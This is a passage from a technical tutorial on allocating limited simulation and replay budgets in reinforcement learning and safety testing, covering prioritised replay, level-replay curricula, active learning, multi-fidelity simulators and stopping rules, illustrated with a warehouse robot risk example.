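The choice is uniform when α = 0. With α = 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues chose, the learner replays a transition about four times as often as one with a tenth of the error. New transitions start with the highest priority, so the learner replays each at least once. It updates a transition's error only when it replays that transition, so one with a small error the first time may not be replayed again for a long time.

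Picking transitions unevenly also changes the values the network converges to. To correct this, the method multiplies each update by a weight

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored transitions. At β = 1 the correction is complete. A transition with a large error then comes up often but moves the network less each time, so its average influence is the same as under uniform replay. Schaul and colleagues raised β from 0.4 to 1 during training, on the hypothesis that a small bias matters little while the policy and the targets are still changing. Prioritised replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari video games.

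Even at β = 1, the weights restore only the proportions in the memory, which may differ from those in deployment. In the warehouse, 39% of the stored runs started at the crossing, which accounts for 8% of deployment. Training a critic with the full correction would still give the crossing about five times its share of deployment.

### Why large errors attract noise

Schaul and colleagues acknowledged that the error is a poor guide when rewards are noisy. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues give the reason. If the target has mean r̄ and the network predicts Q, the expected squared error is

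E[δ²] = (r̄ − Q)² + Var(target)

Learning shrinks (r̄ − Q)² but leaves the variance unchanged, so the noise trap affects stored data as well as new runs.

Suppose the warehouse critic predicts the risks estimated earlier from counts: 0.016 for the open floor, 0.5 for the crossing and 0.25 for the ramp. For simplicity, each run is one stored item whose target is its outcome. Every run from the crossing has an error of 0.5, whether or not it failed. The two safe runs from the ramp have an error of 0.25 each. With α = 0.6, the crossing gets 82% of the replay, although its risk is already fairly well known.

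### Priority by information gained

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues propose an alternative, Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay (UPER), which keeps the sampling formula and changes only the priority. They derive the new priority from how much one more sample would reveal about an unknown mean.

Suppose the learner's uncertainty about the mean is bell-shaped with variance E, the epistemic part, and one sample has noise variance A, the aleatoric part. After one sample, the remaining variance is EA / (E + A). The entropy of a bell-shaped distribution with variance σ² is ½ ln(2πeσ²), so the fall in entropy is

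½ ln E − ½ ln(EA / (E + A)) = ½ ln(1 + E/A)

The priority therefore depends on the ratio of the two uncertainties, E/A. For the warehouse's Beta posteriors, this ratio is exactly 1/(n + 2) after n runs. It is 1/42 at the crossing and 1/4 on the ramp, giving priorities of 0.012 and 0.112. A stored run from the ramp has more than nine times the priority of one from the crossing, whereas error-based priority gave it half the crossing run's priority.

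| Starting state | Stored runs | Share of replay, uniform | Share, by error | Share, by information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 60 | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Crossing | 40 | 39% | 82% | 42% |
| Ramp | 2 | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| Dock | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dock stays at zero in every column, because no way of replaying data can supply a run that nobody has made.

In the full method, E also includes the squared distance to the observed target. Once the network has learned the mean, this term averages A, so E/A averages about 1 however noisy the transition is. Dividing by A therefore keeps the noisiest transitions from getting the highest priority, but it doesn't reduce their priority to zero.

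Another problem when learning risk is that the derivation assumes a fresh sample, whereas replay trains the network on the same one again. If a critic trains on the ramp's two safe runs often enough, every member of its ensemble may predict a risk near zero there. The members would then agree, although two safe runs are compatible with a risk as high as 78%. Uncertainty measured after heavy replay is therefore a doubtful basis for choosing new runs.

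### How well UPER works

In the slot-machine test described earlier, prioritizing machines by information gain also beat prioritizing those the learner had used least. Usage counts don't account for estimates improving more slowly on noisy machines. But the memory held only one result per machine, which was replaced by a new one each time the learner picked that machine. The test is therefore closer to choosing where to make new runs than to replaying old ones.

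In the gridworld test, which used a real replay memory, an agent crossed a patch of cells with random rewards early in each episode and could find a larger, fixed reward at the end. Uniform replay concentrated on the early steps, which fill the memory first. Error-based replay concentrated on the noisy cells, and UPER on the later part of the route. The agent learned fastest when replay used UPER or prioritized rarely visited states. Error-based replay was slower but still beat uniform replay, so prioritizing can help even when it favors noisy experience.

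On 57 Atari games, UPER had a higher median score throughout training than uniform replay and ordinary prioritised replay. The gain might have come from its agent's ensemble of ten predictors, so Carrasco-Davis and colleagues also trained the same ensemble with other priorities. Information gain, which UPER uses, did better than prediction error, epistemic uncertainty alone and uniform sampling. UPER took about 162 hours to train, compared with 150 for ordinary prioritised replay.

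The evidence is somewhat weak because each result averages only three training runs per game. The researchers also tuned UPER's settings on five of the games, including Asterix and Chopper Command, the two they highlight for the largest gains, but kept the older methods at their published settings.

### Replaying whole levels

A *level* is one configuration of a training environment, such as a particular maze or warehouse layout. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) applies prioritisation to levels. Its method, PLR, uses past runs to choose the agent's next level and then runs the current policy on it, so every replay uses some of the simulation budget.

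After each run, PLR gives the level a score:

S = (1/T) · Σₜ | Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ |

T is the length of the run. The inner sum adds up the prediction errors from step t onwards, with later ones discounted by γλ, so it measures how far the rest of the run departed from what the agent's value network predicted at step t. Jiang and colleagues expect the score to be highest on levels at the limit of the agent's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so its predictions remain inaccurate. On levels far beyond its ability, the agent fails every time and learns to predict that, so the errors are small.

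PLR ranks the levels by score and gives each a share proportional to (1/rank)^(1/b), where a smaller b favours the top levels more strongly. A score describes the policy that made the last run on that level, so it goes out of date. PLR therefore mixes in a second distribution, in which a level's share is proportional to its *staleness*, the number of episodes since its last run:

P(level) = (1 − ρ) · (share by score) + ρ · (share by staleness)

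Take three levels, with b = 1 and ρ = 0.3:

| Level | Score | Episodes since last run | Share by score | Share by staleness | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 0.1 | 15 | 18% | 75% | 35% |

Level C has the lowest score but overtakes B because its score is the oldest. Before each episode, PLR also randomly selects either a replay or an unseen level. With a fixed set of training levels, Jiang and colleagues set the chance of replay to the share of levels already seen, so the runs shift gradually from new levels to old ones.

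"Prioritized Level Replay" (PLR) trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on unseen levels. PLR did significantly better than uniform sampling on 10 of the 16 games. Each agent trained for 25 million steps, or 50,000 runs at 500 steps per run, so the result gives little evidence of what PLR would achieve with 100 runs.

The score has the same weakness as error-based replay, since a level with random outcomes also keeps producing errors. PLR also does not guarantee good performance on the hardest levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modifies PLR to add a guarantee that holds if the choice of levels and the policy reach an equilibrium. The modified version trains the policy only on replayed levels, so if half the runs go to new levels, that half is used only for scoring.

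Training can repeat a level without running the simulator if a learned model takes the simulator's place. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recorded play and ran PLR inside it, storing the starting state and length of each imagined run. Their agents trained without further access to the real games and handled unseen levels better than agents trained with earlier methods. This approach is attractive when the simulator is slow, but only where recorded runs exist. The warehouse's 102 runs would give a world model no basis for predicting what happens at the dock.

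### Regret and learnability

Training on a level helps only if the policy can improve there, and prediction error measures that indirectly. Regret is a more direct measure, but it has to be estimated, commonly in one of two ways. *Positive value loss* is the PLR score with negative sums set to zero, so it counts only the parts of a run that went better than predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo* is the agent's best result so far on the level minus the agent's predicted value, averaged over the run.

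Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo both, in practice, favour levels that the agent already solves most of the time. The agent tends to do worse than predicted on hard levels, which positive value loss ignores, and maximum Monte Carlo can't register a gap until the agent has had at least one good result.

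*Learnability* avoids estimating the best result. For a success rate p it is

p(1 − p)

which is zero if the agent always or never succeeds and highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. *No Regrets* (2024) takes the definition from earlier work, which showed for two simple kinds of learner that training on the most learnable level is the same as greedily maximising expected improvement. It then tested how well the two regret estimates track learnability. The correlation was poor, and sampling levels by learnability directly often gave better agents.

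How damaging that finding is depends on whether learnability is the right measure. Its formula, p(1 − p), is also the outcome variance that causes the noise trap. In a maze with fixed rules, an agent that succeeds half the time is choosing inconsistently, and training can correct that. At the crossing, the failures may come from forklifts that no policy could avoid.

Suppose the best possible driving would cut the risk at the crossing from 0.5 to 0.1, but the risk at the dock only from 0.3 to 0.28. The regrets are then 0.4 and 0.02, while the learnabilities are 0.25 and 0.21. The two places have similar learnability, even though training would help a great deal at the crossing and hardly at all at the dock. RARE's racetrack test showed a similar problem with choosing states by low success rate. For the warehouse's owner, the crossing comes first by either measure, and weighting regret by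 frequency makes the gap much larger, at 3.2 percentage points of overall failure rate for the crossing against 0.01 for the dock.

Measuring learnability also takes many runs. Estimating one success rate near 0.5 to within 0.1 takes about 96 runs, nearly all of the warehouse's remaining budget.

The success rate must also reflect real attempts at the level's goal. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write new levels for the survival game Craftax as short programs, and used learnability to choose which levels to build on and replay. Agents tended to ignore a level's goal and collect the game's easy rewards, so a level they ignored looked the same as one that was too hard. A large bonus for reaching the goal fixed this. The researchers also reserved 20% of the simulation for the original game, to keep training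 from drifting from it. The final agents' average return was 17% higher than the best earlier method's.

### Maximised negative advantage and DEGen

Mead and colleagues propose a regret estimate based on promising positions that the agent reached and then wasted. Suppose an agent starts a maze with a predicted success rate of 0.3. It finds a key, which raises the prediction to 0.8, and then gets lost. If the maze is deterministic and the predictions are accurate, the same moves would always lead back to the position worth 0.8, so the best policy must succeed at least 80% of the time from the start. The regret is therefore at least 0.5. In general,

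regret ≥ maxₖ [rewards before step k + γᵏ · V(sₖ)] − V(s₀)

where V is the predicted value of a state. Their score, *maximised negative advantage* (MNA), averages estimates of this kind over every step of the run and over different distances ahead. Because an overoptimistic V could make an impossible level look promising, the score is zero for any level the agent has never solved.

They combined MNA with DEGen, a second network that learns to build levels. DEGen fills in each part of a maze only when the agent first sees that part, so it can learn which individual choices made the level hard. The main test used mazes in which the agent may need a key to open a locked door, and another used Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives the share of hand-designed test levels that the trained agents solved, averaged over eight training runs. ACCEL is a version of PLR that makes small edits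 to high-scoring levels.

| How the method chose training levels | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Learnability | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR, MNA | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.72 | **0.51** |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen, MNA | **0.93** | 0.49 |

On the key mazes, PLR with either of the older scores did worse than choosing levels at random. Most random mazes can be solved without the key, and with those scores the agent kept training on them.

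In Sokoban, the order reversed for ACCEL, and the older score worked better. Mead and colleagues suggest that this is because most solvable Sokoban levels are hard anyway, so hard ones are no longer difficult to find. Random sampling failed completely because most random Sokoban levels are impossible. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with random pairs of instructions and mazes, few of which were solvable. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost no test problems, while those trained with regret-based replay did far better.

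DEGen's advantage over replay appeared mainly in large mazes. With training mazes 21 cells across instead of 13, it solved 80% of the test levels, compared with 43% for PLR with MNA. At 17 cells the two performed about equally. DEGen took about four times as long to train. The reasoning behind MNA assumes a deterministic environment. If a person steps out in front of the warehouse robot, the predicted value drops just as it would after a mistake, so the score would count bad luck as regret.

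### PACE: scoring a level by how much the policy changes

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, measure how far one training update on a level moves the policy's parameters. Let θ be the parameters, J the expected return on the level and g the gradient of J, the direction in which J rises fastest. A small change Δθ improves J by about g · Δθ. If the update is a plain gradient step of size η, then Δθ = ηg, so g = Δθ/η and

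improvement ≈ ‖Δθ‖² / η

PACE makes one run on a new level, computes a trial update, records this score and discards the update. It keeps the highest-scoring levels and chooses which to replay by rank and staleness, as PLR does. Scoring a level takes only that one run, far fewer than measuring a success rate would.

Yuan and colleagues say that the derivation is an idealisation, since practical training algorithms do not take plain gradient steps. The gradient also comes from a single run, so it is noisy. The expected squared length of a noisy gradient is the squared length of the true one plus the variance of the noise, which is the same form as the expected squared prediction error. A level with random outcomes can therefore score highly even when there is nothing left to learn. The score also measures improvement on the level itself, which may not carry over to other levels.

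PACE solved 96.4% of 12 hand-designed mazes, compared with 80.8% for PLR, the best earlier method. These figures are interquartile means (the average of the middle half of the results) over ten training runs per method. On mazes 51 cells across, far larger than the 15-cell ones used in training, PACE solved 72.3%. In Craftax it scored 0.694, against 0.618 for the strongest alternative, but the confidence intervals were 0.53 to 0.85 and 0.36 to 0.83, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison left out learnability and MNA. The maze training alone took 246 million steps, or about half a million runs of 500 steps.

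### Choosing problems for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice when they train a model on mathematics or reasoning problems. The model writes several long answers to each problem, a checker marks them right or wrong, and the model learns from the difference between the right and wrong answers. Generating each answer takes a lot of computation.

A common training method, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight answers per problem, this happens less than 1% of the time when the model's success rate is 0.5, but 66% of the time when it is 0.05. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) predicts which problems will give mixed results before the model attempts them.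 Its training batches contained more of these problems than ordinary GRPO's, and training converged faster.

*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) does this with the Beta posterior from the warehouse example, keeping one posterior per problem for the model's success rate. At each training step, before the model writes any answers, the method draws a random value from every posterior (Thompson sampling) and picks the problems whose values are closest to a target of about 0.5. The predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones, and drawing from the posteriors takes so little compute that the method can consider every problem in the collection at each step.

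This rule suits training but would be a poor way to learn risk. A problem with 20 successes in 40 attempts and one that the model has never tried both have a predicted success rate of 0.5. A value drawn for the familiar problem falls between 0.4 and 0.6 about 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the untried problem, so the rule usually selects the familiar one. In the warehouse, it would select the crossing more often than the dock. This preference is reasonable for a language model because the randomness comes from the model's own choice of words, which training can change.

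Separate posteriors also don't use results on one problem to estimate success on another. *DARE* (2026) describes a method that does. At each step, the current model attempts a small random set of reference problems, and a small network predicts the success rates of all the others from how closely their text resembles that of the reference problems. Like the Gaussian process over simulator states, this network is a surrogate that relies on similar inputs having similar outcomes.

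## Dividing a limited budget and knowing when to stop

We can use an acquisition score to choose which state to simulate next, but we must separately decide how many runs to make before trusting the score, whether a simulator that needs less compute could handle some of the runs, and when to stop.

In the warehouse, a short calculation gives the best way to divide the 100 remaining runs. If a state's risk has a Beta posterior with parameters a and b and variance v, then n more runs should lower the variance, on average, to

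v · (a + b) / (a + b + n)

The best plan for a risk map minimises the sum of these variances over the four kinds of state. The best plan for one overall failure rate minimises the same sum with each variance multiplied by the square of the state's frequency. The table compares both with two plans that use no score.

| | Random from deployment | Even split | Best for risk map | Best for overall rate |
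|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on open floor | about 90 | 25 | 0 | 85 |
| Runs at crossing | about 8 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Runs on ramp | 1 or 2 | 25 | 40 | 4 |
| Runs at dock | 0 or 1 | 25 | 45 | 1 |
| Typical uncertainty about one state's risk | 0.16 | 0.062 | **0.054** | 0.14 |
| Uncertainty about the overall rate (percentage points) | 1.11 | 1.30 | 1.52 | **1.10** |

The typical uncertainty, the root mean square of the four standard deviations, is 0.18 before any of the 100 runs. Random sampling barely reduces it, but an even split achieves most of the reduction that the best plan does. For estimating the overall rate, random sampling is almost as good as the best plan. Choosing a plan that suits the aim therefore matters much more here than optimising that plan.

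Targeting can help more when a simulator has thousands of distinct states and the budget cannot cover them all. But the tester then has to learn the score from data, and early scores may be poor.

### Spreading runs before trusting a score

The Beta posterior gives a usable uncertainty estimate from the first run, but a neural network trained on a handful of examples often doesn't. Researchers call the resulting failure of targeted selection the *cold start* problem. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) studies it in image classification, where paying someone to label an image corresponds to an expensive run. The paper cites several earlier studies in which random selection beat most other selection methods for deep networks when labels were few.

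Their explanation is that small and large budgets need opposite strategies. Suppose a share p of the data is easy to learn and the rest is hard, and the learner handles the two parts separately. If E(m) is the error after m easy examples, and each hard example teaches only α times as much, the total error is

p · E(m₁) + (1 − p) · E(αm₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of easy and hard examples. With few examples, the easy part improves quickly and the hard part barely moves, so extra examples should come from the easy part. Later, the easy part has little error left to remove and the hard part deserves more. For E(m) = e⁻ᵐ, p = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the switch comes at a total of about 4.7 examples. Real learners need far more data than this toy curve, so only the direction of the switch carries over.

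For small budgets, Hacohen and colleagues propose grouping the images into one cluster for each label the budget allows, then labelling the most typical image in each cluster. With ten labels on a standard set of small photographs, and a learner that also used the unlabelled images, this gave 93.2% accuracy, which they report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

A tester rarely knows in advance whether a budget counts as small. A follow-up, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), decides this experimentally by comparing two simple rules with random choice. One rule favours typical examples and the other favours atypical ones. More sophisticated rules led to the same decision at every budget tested.

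Only part of this advice applies to a risk map. Starting with varied, typical states is still sensible, because it gives the surrogate something to learn from. But neglecting the hard states is not sensible, because the theory measures average error over the data as they naturally occur, so mistakes in a rare region count for little, whereas accuracy at the dock matters as much to a risk map as accuracy on the open floor.

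Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ELMO*, compared uncertainty-guided and random selection on a simulation that predicts whether the edge of the hot plasma in a fusion device will become unstable. Simulating one plasma configuration takes about 21 minutes on 128 processor cores. The uncertainty-guided method trained a Gaussian process on 200 random configurations, then repeatedly added the 200 whose predictions were most uncertain. Both methods started with the same 200 configurations and ended with the whole pool of about 2,700, so their results could differ only for training sets between those sizes.

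At intermediate sizes, uncertainty-guided selection was usually more accurate on average, but the gain was modest and the two methods' ranges over five random splits of the data overlapped. Li and colleagues attribute this to the pool containing many similar configurations. Because they had run every simulation beforehand, the study saved no runs itself, but its comparison measures how many a tester might save.

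The pool also had gaps, because about half of the 7,992 requested configurations never produced a usable starting equilibrium. These failures were most common at high pressure gradients and currents. Ranking the remaining configurations by score cannot fill these gaps. A warehouse simulator that crashed during violent collisions would similarly lack data on the states where risk matters most.

### Building on runs already made

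Stored runs can replace some or all of the initial spread. The warehouse's 102 runs already cover the open floor and the crossing, provided the policy and simulator have not changed since.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Offline Policy Improvement*, Dukkipati, Ayyagari and colleagues (2025) start from a stored dataset and collect only what it lacks. They train several networks to represent each state as a short list of numbers, so that consecutive states get similar lists. Each new run starts from the candidate state on which the networks disagree most. During the run, the agent considers several actions suggested by its current policy and sometimes takes the one on which the networks disagree most. The run ends early if the agent reaches familiar states.

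On a difficult maze, the researchers tested the choice of starts and the choice of actions separately. The table gives the final policy's score, where higher is better.

| How the agent explores | Ordinary starts | Most uncertain starts |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 25.0 | 74.6 |
| Current policy | 0.2 | 139.9 |
| Most uncertain actions | −1.5 | **176.3** |

Choosing uncertain actions helped considerably when runs started from uncertain states, but not when they started from ordinary ones. If the simulator cannot start in a chosen state, a separate policy trained on the stored data first takes the agent to a nearby state.

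Across the tasks with a clear result, the method needed 25% to 75% fewer new steps to match ordinary fine-tuning. Its largest gains in score came in the mazes, where Dukkipati and colleagues removed stored data near the goal. In walking and running tasks, where they thinned the data at random, the combined score rose only from 310 to 330. Targeted collection is therefore most useful when the stored data are missing a specific region.

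Ending runs early saves computation but can lose the outcome needed to estimate risk. If a run from the dock stops when the robot reaches the familiar open floor, the data won't show whether it would have ended in a collision. A safety critic can estimate the risk for the rest of the run, but any error in that estimate then enters the new data.

### Screening with a cheaper simulator

A faster simulator can save time even if it misses most failures, as long as the tester knows when to trust its results. Sorokin and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether the fast and detailed simulators will produce the same test outcome for a scenario. This is easier than predicting what the driving software will do, because the classifier only has to learn where the extra detail changes the outcome.

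The classifier was trained on 592 scenarios that were run in both simulators, each labeled by whether the outcomes matched. During testing, a search algorithm proposes scenarios and modifies the most dangerous ones to create more. If the classifier gives a probability above 0.8 that the simulators will agree, the scenario runs in the faster simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. Every failure found in the faster simulator is later checked in the detailed one.

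The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per session. The surrogate method predicts how dangerous each scenario is and skips the simulation when its prediction is clear enough.

| Test | Session | Cheap only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | **247** |
| Car cutting in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | **177** |
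| Highway lane change | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | **44** |

SimFusion also used 31% fewer detailed simulations than testing with the detailed simulator alone. Sorokin and colleagues tested the classifier's contribution by replacing it with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion found 17% more failures with the classifier than with random choice for one driving system and 22% more for the other. They conclude that the gains come from learning where detail matters, but mixing the two simulators, even at random, seems to have provided much of the benefit. If SimFusion's 44 failures on the highway test were 22% more than random choice found, random choice found about 36, more than twice the 16 that the detailed simulator found alone.

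Collecting paired runs to set up the emergency-braking test took 7.4 hours. Including this time, spread over six sessions, raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. For a single three-hour session, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone. Set-up also used an average of about 200 paired scenarios per test, twice the warehouse's remaining budget.

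Some failures are missed because the simpler simulator passes scenarios that would fail in the detailed one. The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator, and 20% of those in the braking test and 16% of those in the highway test failed in the detailed one. This is acceptable when searching for bugs, because the method still finds more of them overall, but in a risk map each missed failure would count as evidence of safety. The classifier also became less reliable as the search moved towards dangerous scenarios. In the braking test, the share of agreements it recognised fell from 97% to 72%.

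*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* treats the cheap source as a clue instead of a verdict. Its *target* is the system that matters, such as a real robot, and its *proxy* is a cheaper stand-in, such as a simulator. To estimate the danger of a scenario, the method takes n nearby scenarios and gets both a surrogate's prediction for the target and a proxy result for each. It then runs the proxy on k more nearby scenarios and calculates

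estimate = average prediction − β · (average of the n proxy results − average of the k proxy results)

If the n scenarios happened to look worse than their surroundings in the proxy, the correction lowers the estimate. Statisticians call this a *control variate*. The best β is proportional to the covariance between the predictions and the proxy results, and leaves this fraction of the original variance:

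1 − ρ² · k / (n + k)

where ρ is their correlation. Even with unlimited proxy runs, a correlation of 0.5 removes only 25% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.15 removes about 2%.

The experiments followed the same pattern. In a motion-planning test, the correlation was about 0.15 and the proxy helped little. In a car-detection test that used synthetic copies of street scenes as the proxy, the correlation was about 0.5, and 24% of the selected scenarios were failures, compared with 14% when extra surrogate predictions replaced the proxy results. If the proxy is useless, β shrinks towards zero and the tester loses only the time spent running it. But the correction reduces variance without removing the surrogate's bias. The correlation is also calculated from surrogate predictions, so a surrogate that shares the proxy's errors can make the proxy look better than it is.

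An experiment on a real four-legged robot had an even smaller budget than the warehouse's, with 30 real runs, ten of them random, and 2,000 simulated runs of about two seconds each. About 20% of the method's tests revealed severe failures to follow speed commands, while an earlier method found none. Each figure averages only two repetitions.

### Repeating a state or trying a new one

When outcomes are random, a second run from the same state can be more useful than a first run from another state. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, compare the two options by how much each would reduce a Gaussian process's variance, averaged over all states. The result depends on how noisy the outcomes are at each state.

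For example, take two positions on the ramp, A and B, whose risks have a correlation of 0.8. Give each an initial variance of 1, so the total is 2, and suppose that one run from A has a noise variance of 0.5. After that run, the total is 0.91. The next run would change it as follows:

| Next run | Noise variance of that run | Total variance left |
|---|---|---|
| A again | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | **0.53** |
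| B | 2 | 0.75 |

If A and B are equally noisy, simulating the new position, B, is the better choice. If B is four times as noisy as A, the tester learns more about both positions together by repeating A. For each possible new state, Binois and colleagues derive a noise level above which repeating an existing state is always better.

Repeats also measure noise directly, because the starting state stays the same. They make the Gaussian process faster without approximation, since it can use the average of the repeats from each state as one data point with proportionally less noise. With 1,000 runs from 100 distinct states, the main matrix calculation takes about a thousandth of the computation.

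A simple score undervalues repeats because it accounts for only the next run. Trying a new state now also creates an option to repeat it later, and repeating now delays committing to a new state. Binois and colleagues therefore look several runs ahead and include future repeats. Looking further ahead leads to more repetition, so they adjust how far ahead they look during the experiment, depending on whether speed or accuracy matters more.

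Pass-or-fail results are least noisy in very safe states, but one pass there barely helps distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk. A tester who doesn't trust the assumption, built into the kernel, that nearby states have similar risks must simulate each state enough times to estimate its risk separately.

### Choosing runs in batches

Several machines can run simulations at once, so a tester often has to choose a batch of states before seeing any results. Taking the highest-scoring states can waste runs because neighbouring states have similar scores. Ten machines might all simulate almost the same loaded robot in the same corner of the dock.

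This is simple to fix with a Gaussian process. Its variance doesn't depend on the results as long as the kernel stays fixed, so the tester can pick the first state, update the variance as though the run had finished, pick the second, and continue until the batch is full. Each planned run lowers the scores of nearby states. The warehouse allocations at the start of this section use the same idea, but they average over possible outcomes because a Beta posterior's variance does depend on the results.

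*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation* first keeps the candidates that lie far from tested scenarios or between known clusters, then discards those whose estimated danger is below a threshold. To choose a batch of five, it divides the remaining candidates into five clusters and takes the candidate nearest the centre of each.

In the car-detection test, choosing the highest-ranked candidates without clustering lowered the share of failures only slightly, from 24% to 22%, but the failures were much more alike, and the measure of their spread dropped from 0.78 to 0.58. Removing the preference for unfamiliar scenarios as well raised the share of failures to 32% but lowered the spread to 0.48. Severe failures occurred in 1% of these tests, compared with 3% for the full method. A tester who counted only failures would have preferred this last version, even though its failures were milder and more alike.

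### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the money or time runs out. It is easy to state in advance, but the answer may not be good enough by then. Testers therefore often add a rule based on uncertainty, such as stopping when every state's standard deviation is below 0.1.

Such a threshold is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimates it uses. In the fusion study, intervals that should have contained 95.4% of the true values contained 86% for one physics model and 74% for the other. Li and colleagues therefore used the uncertainty to rank configurations but not to decide when to stop. They stopped when a batch of 200 configurations improved accuracy on separate validation data by less than 0.0005, on a measure where 1 is perfect. This rule tests the surrogate against real outcomes, but the validation set contained about 580 configurations, and one unlucky batch can end the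 process.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, combine several conditions for testing driving software in simulators that generate traffic scenes with a learned model. Testing may stop when all of these hold over a recent window of runs:

- The runs have added almost no coverage of the required conditions.
- They have revealed almost no new kinds of valid failure.
- The interval around the estimated failure probability is narrow enough.
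- Few of the scenes are physically implausible or otherwise invalid.
- No required condition remains untested.

The tester chooses the window and the limits. Coverage includes only conditions that occurred, because a generated scene may not match the request. In the main experiment, 56 of 360 runs only partly matched the request.

The last condition is essential. Suppose the warehouse tester samples from deployment and sees no new kinds of state or failure for 100 runs. Those runs probably include none from the dock, so there may still be new kinds to find. A list of required conditions prevents this mistake only if it includes the dock.

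The interval condition can also use up a small budget. Narrowing a 95% interval to within 0.1 of the dock's true risk of 0.3 takes about 81 runs. Applying that standard to every kind of state would far exceed the budget.

Checking results repeatedly also raises the chance of approving a state that is too risky. Suppose a tester wants to show that a state's risk is below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving a state whose risk is exactly 10%. A single test could require 29 runs with no failures, 46 with at most one, 61 with at most two, or 76 with at most three. A tester who checks at all four points and approves the state the first time it passes has about a 10% chance of wrongly approving such a state, because each check gives it another chance to pass. The tester should choose one of these tests in advance or use a stricter limit at every check.

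### The case for variety over uncertainty

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) wanted data to train a video model to predict what happens when a robot arm handles objects. They considered sending the robot wherever the model was least certain, but decided this was not worth the trouble. The model's uncertainty kept changing as data arrived, so it was hard to guide the robot reliably, monitor it and keep it safe. Frequent retraining also added work.

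One system collects data by varying the tasks it gives a robot. A vision-language model generates a task from a view of the table, often in unusual words, and a general-purpose robot policy attempts it. Small changes in wording produce different movements, including missed grasps, slips and collisions. The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision.

The team then used the video model to predict the success rates of 18 other robot policies. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with success on the real robot, and were more accurate than those of models trained on human-collected data. Variety alone was not enough, since a model trained on people playing freely with the objects did worst in this test, possibly because they moved the arm in ways the robot policies never would.

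The experiments are good evidence for varied data but weak evidence against targeting, because they did not include an uncertainty-guided robot. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method collects many redundant runs, and suggest prioritising uncertain or under-represented interactions in future. Some redundancy was acceptable in 30 hours of data collected with little human supervision, but a tester with 100 runs has less room for it.

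Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* that exploration that favours novelty may create "islands" of data, far from the rest of the training data. The model then learns about the islands but not about the states in between, where a policy may spend much of its time. In the warehouse, runs that all start deep inside the dock would provide little data on the turn leading into it.

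Their alternative, AIM, looks for places where the choice of action strongly affects what happens next. Its reward for a step from state s to state s′ with action a is

log q(a | s, s′) − log β(a | s) + log ρ(s) − log d(s)

The first two terms are large when the next state makes it easier to tell which action the agent took. β is the probability of that action in the existing data, and q is its probability once the next state is known. The last two terms are large for states that matter for evaluation (frequency ρ) but are rare in the data (frequency d). The first search explores variations on human or expert behaviour, and later searches move further away from it.

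In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the researchers added 500 AIM runs to 3,000 expert demonstrations. The model trained on this data predicted how actions affect the robot's position as well as one trained on 300,000 expert demonstrations. Adding 500 runs from either of two standard novelty-seeking methods did not produce this improvement, and in a longer test both made these predictions slightly worse than training on the 3,000 demonstrations alone. These results fit the island explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers did not measure the gaps directly. But when the evaluated robot deliberately pushed the block away from its goal, the model trained on 300,000 demonstrations was better than the AIM model at predicting the robot and block together.

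AIM normally recalculates its reward after each batch of 100 runs. When Bateman and colleagues instead collected all 500 runs with the first version of the reward, predictions for an ordinary robot policy were about 10% better. This bears on the instability that the *PlayWorld* team encountered, because a tester may be able to compute a score once, check it, and keep it fixed for all the runs.

AIM did not always produce the best model. In a small grid of four rooms, the best model came from taking random actions from uniformly chosen starting states. Random actions from a fixed starting state did much worse, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the variety of starts. A simulator that can reset to any state can provide that variety without scoring states, so a targeted method is worth its extra complexity only if it beats uniform starts, not just random runs from the usual starting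 point.

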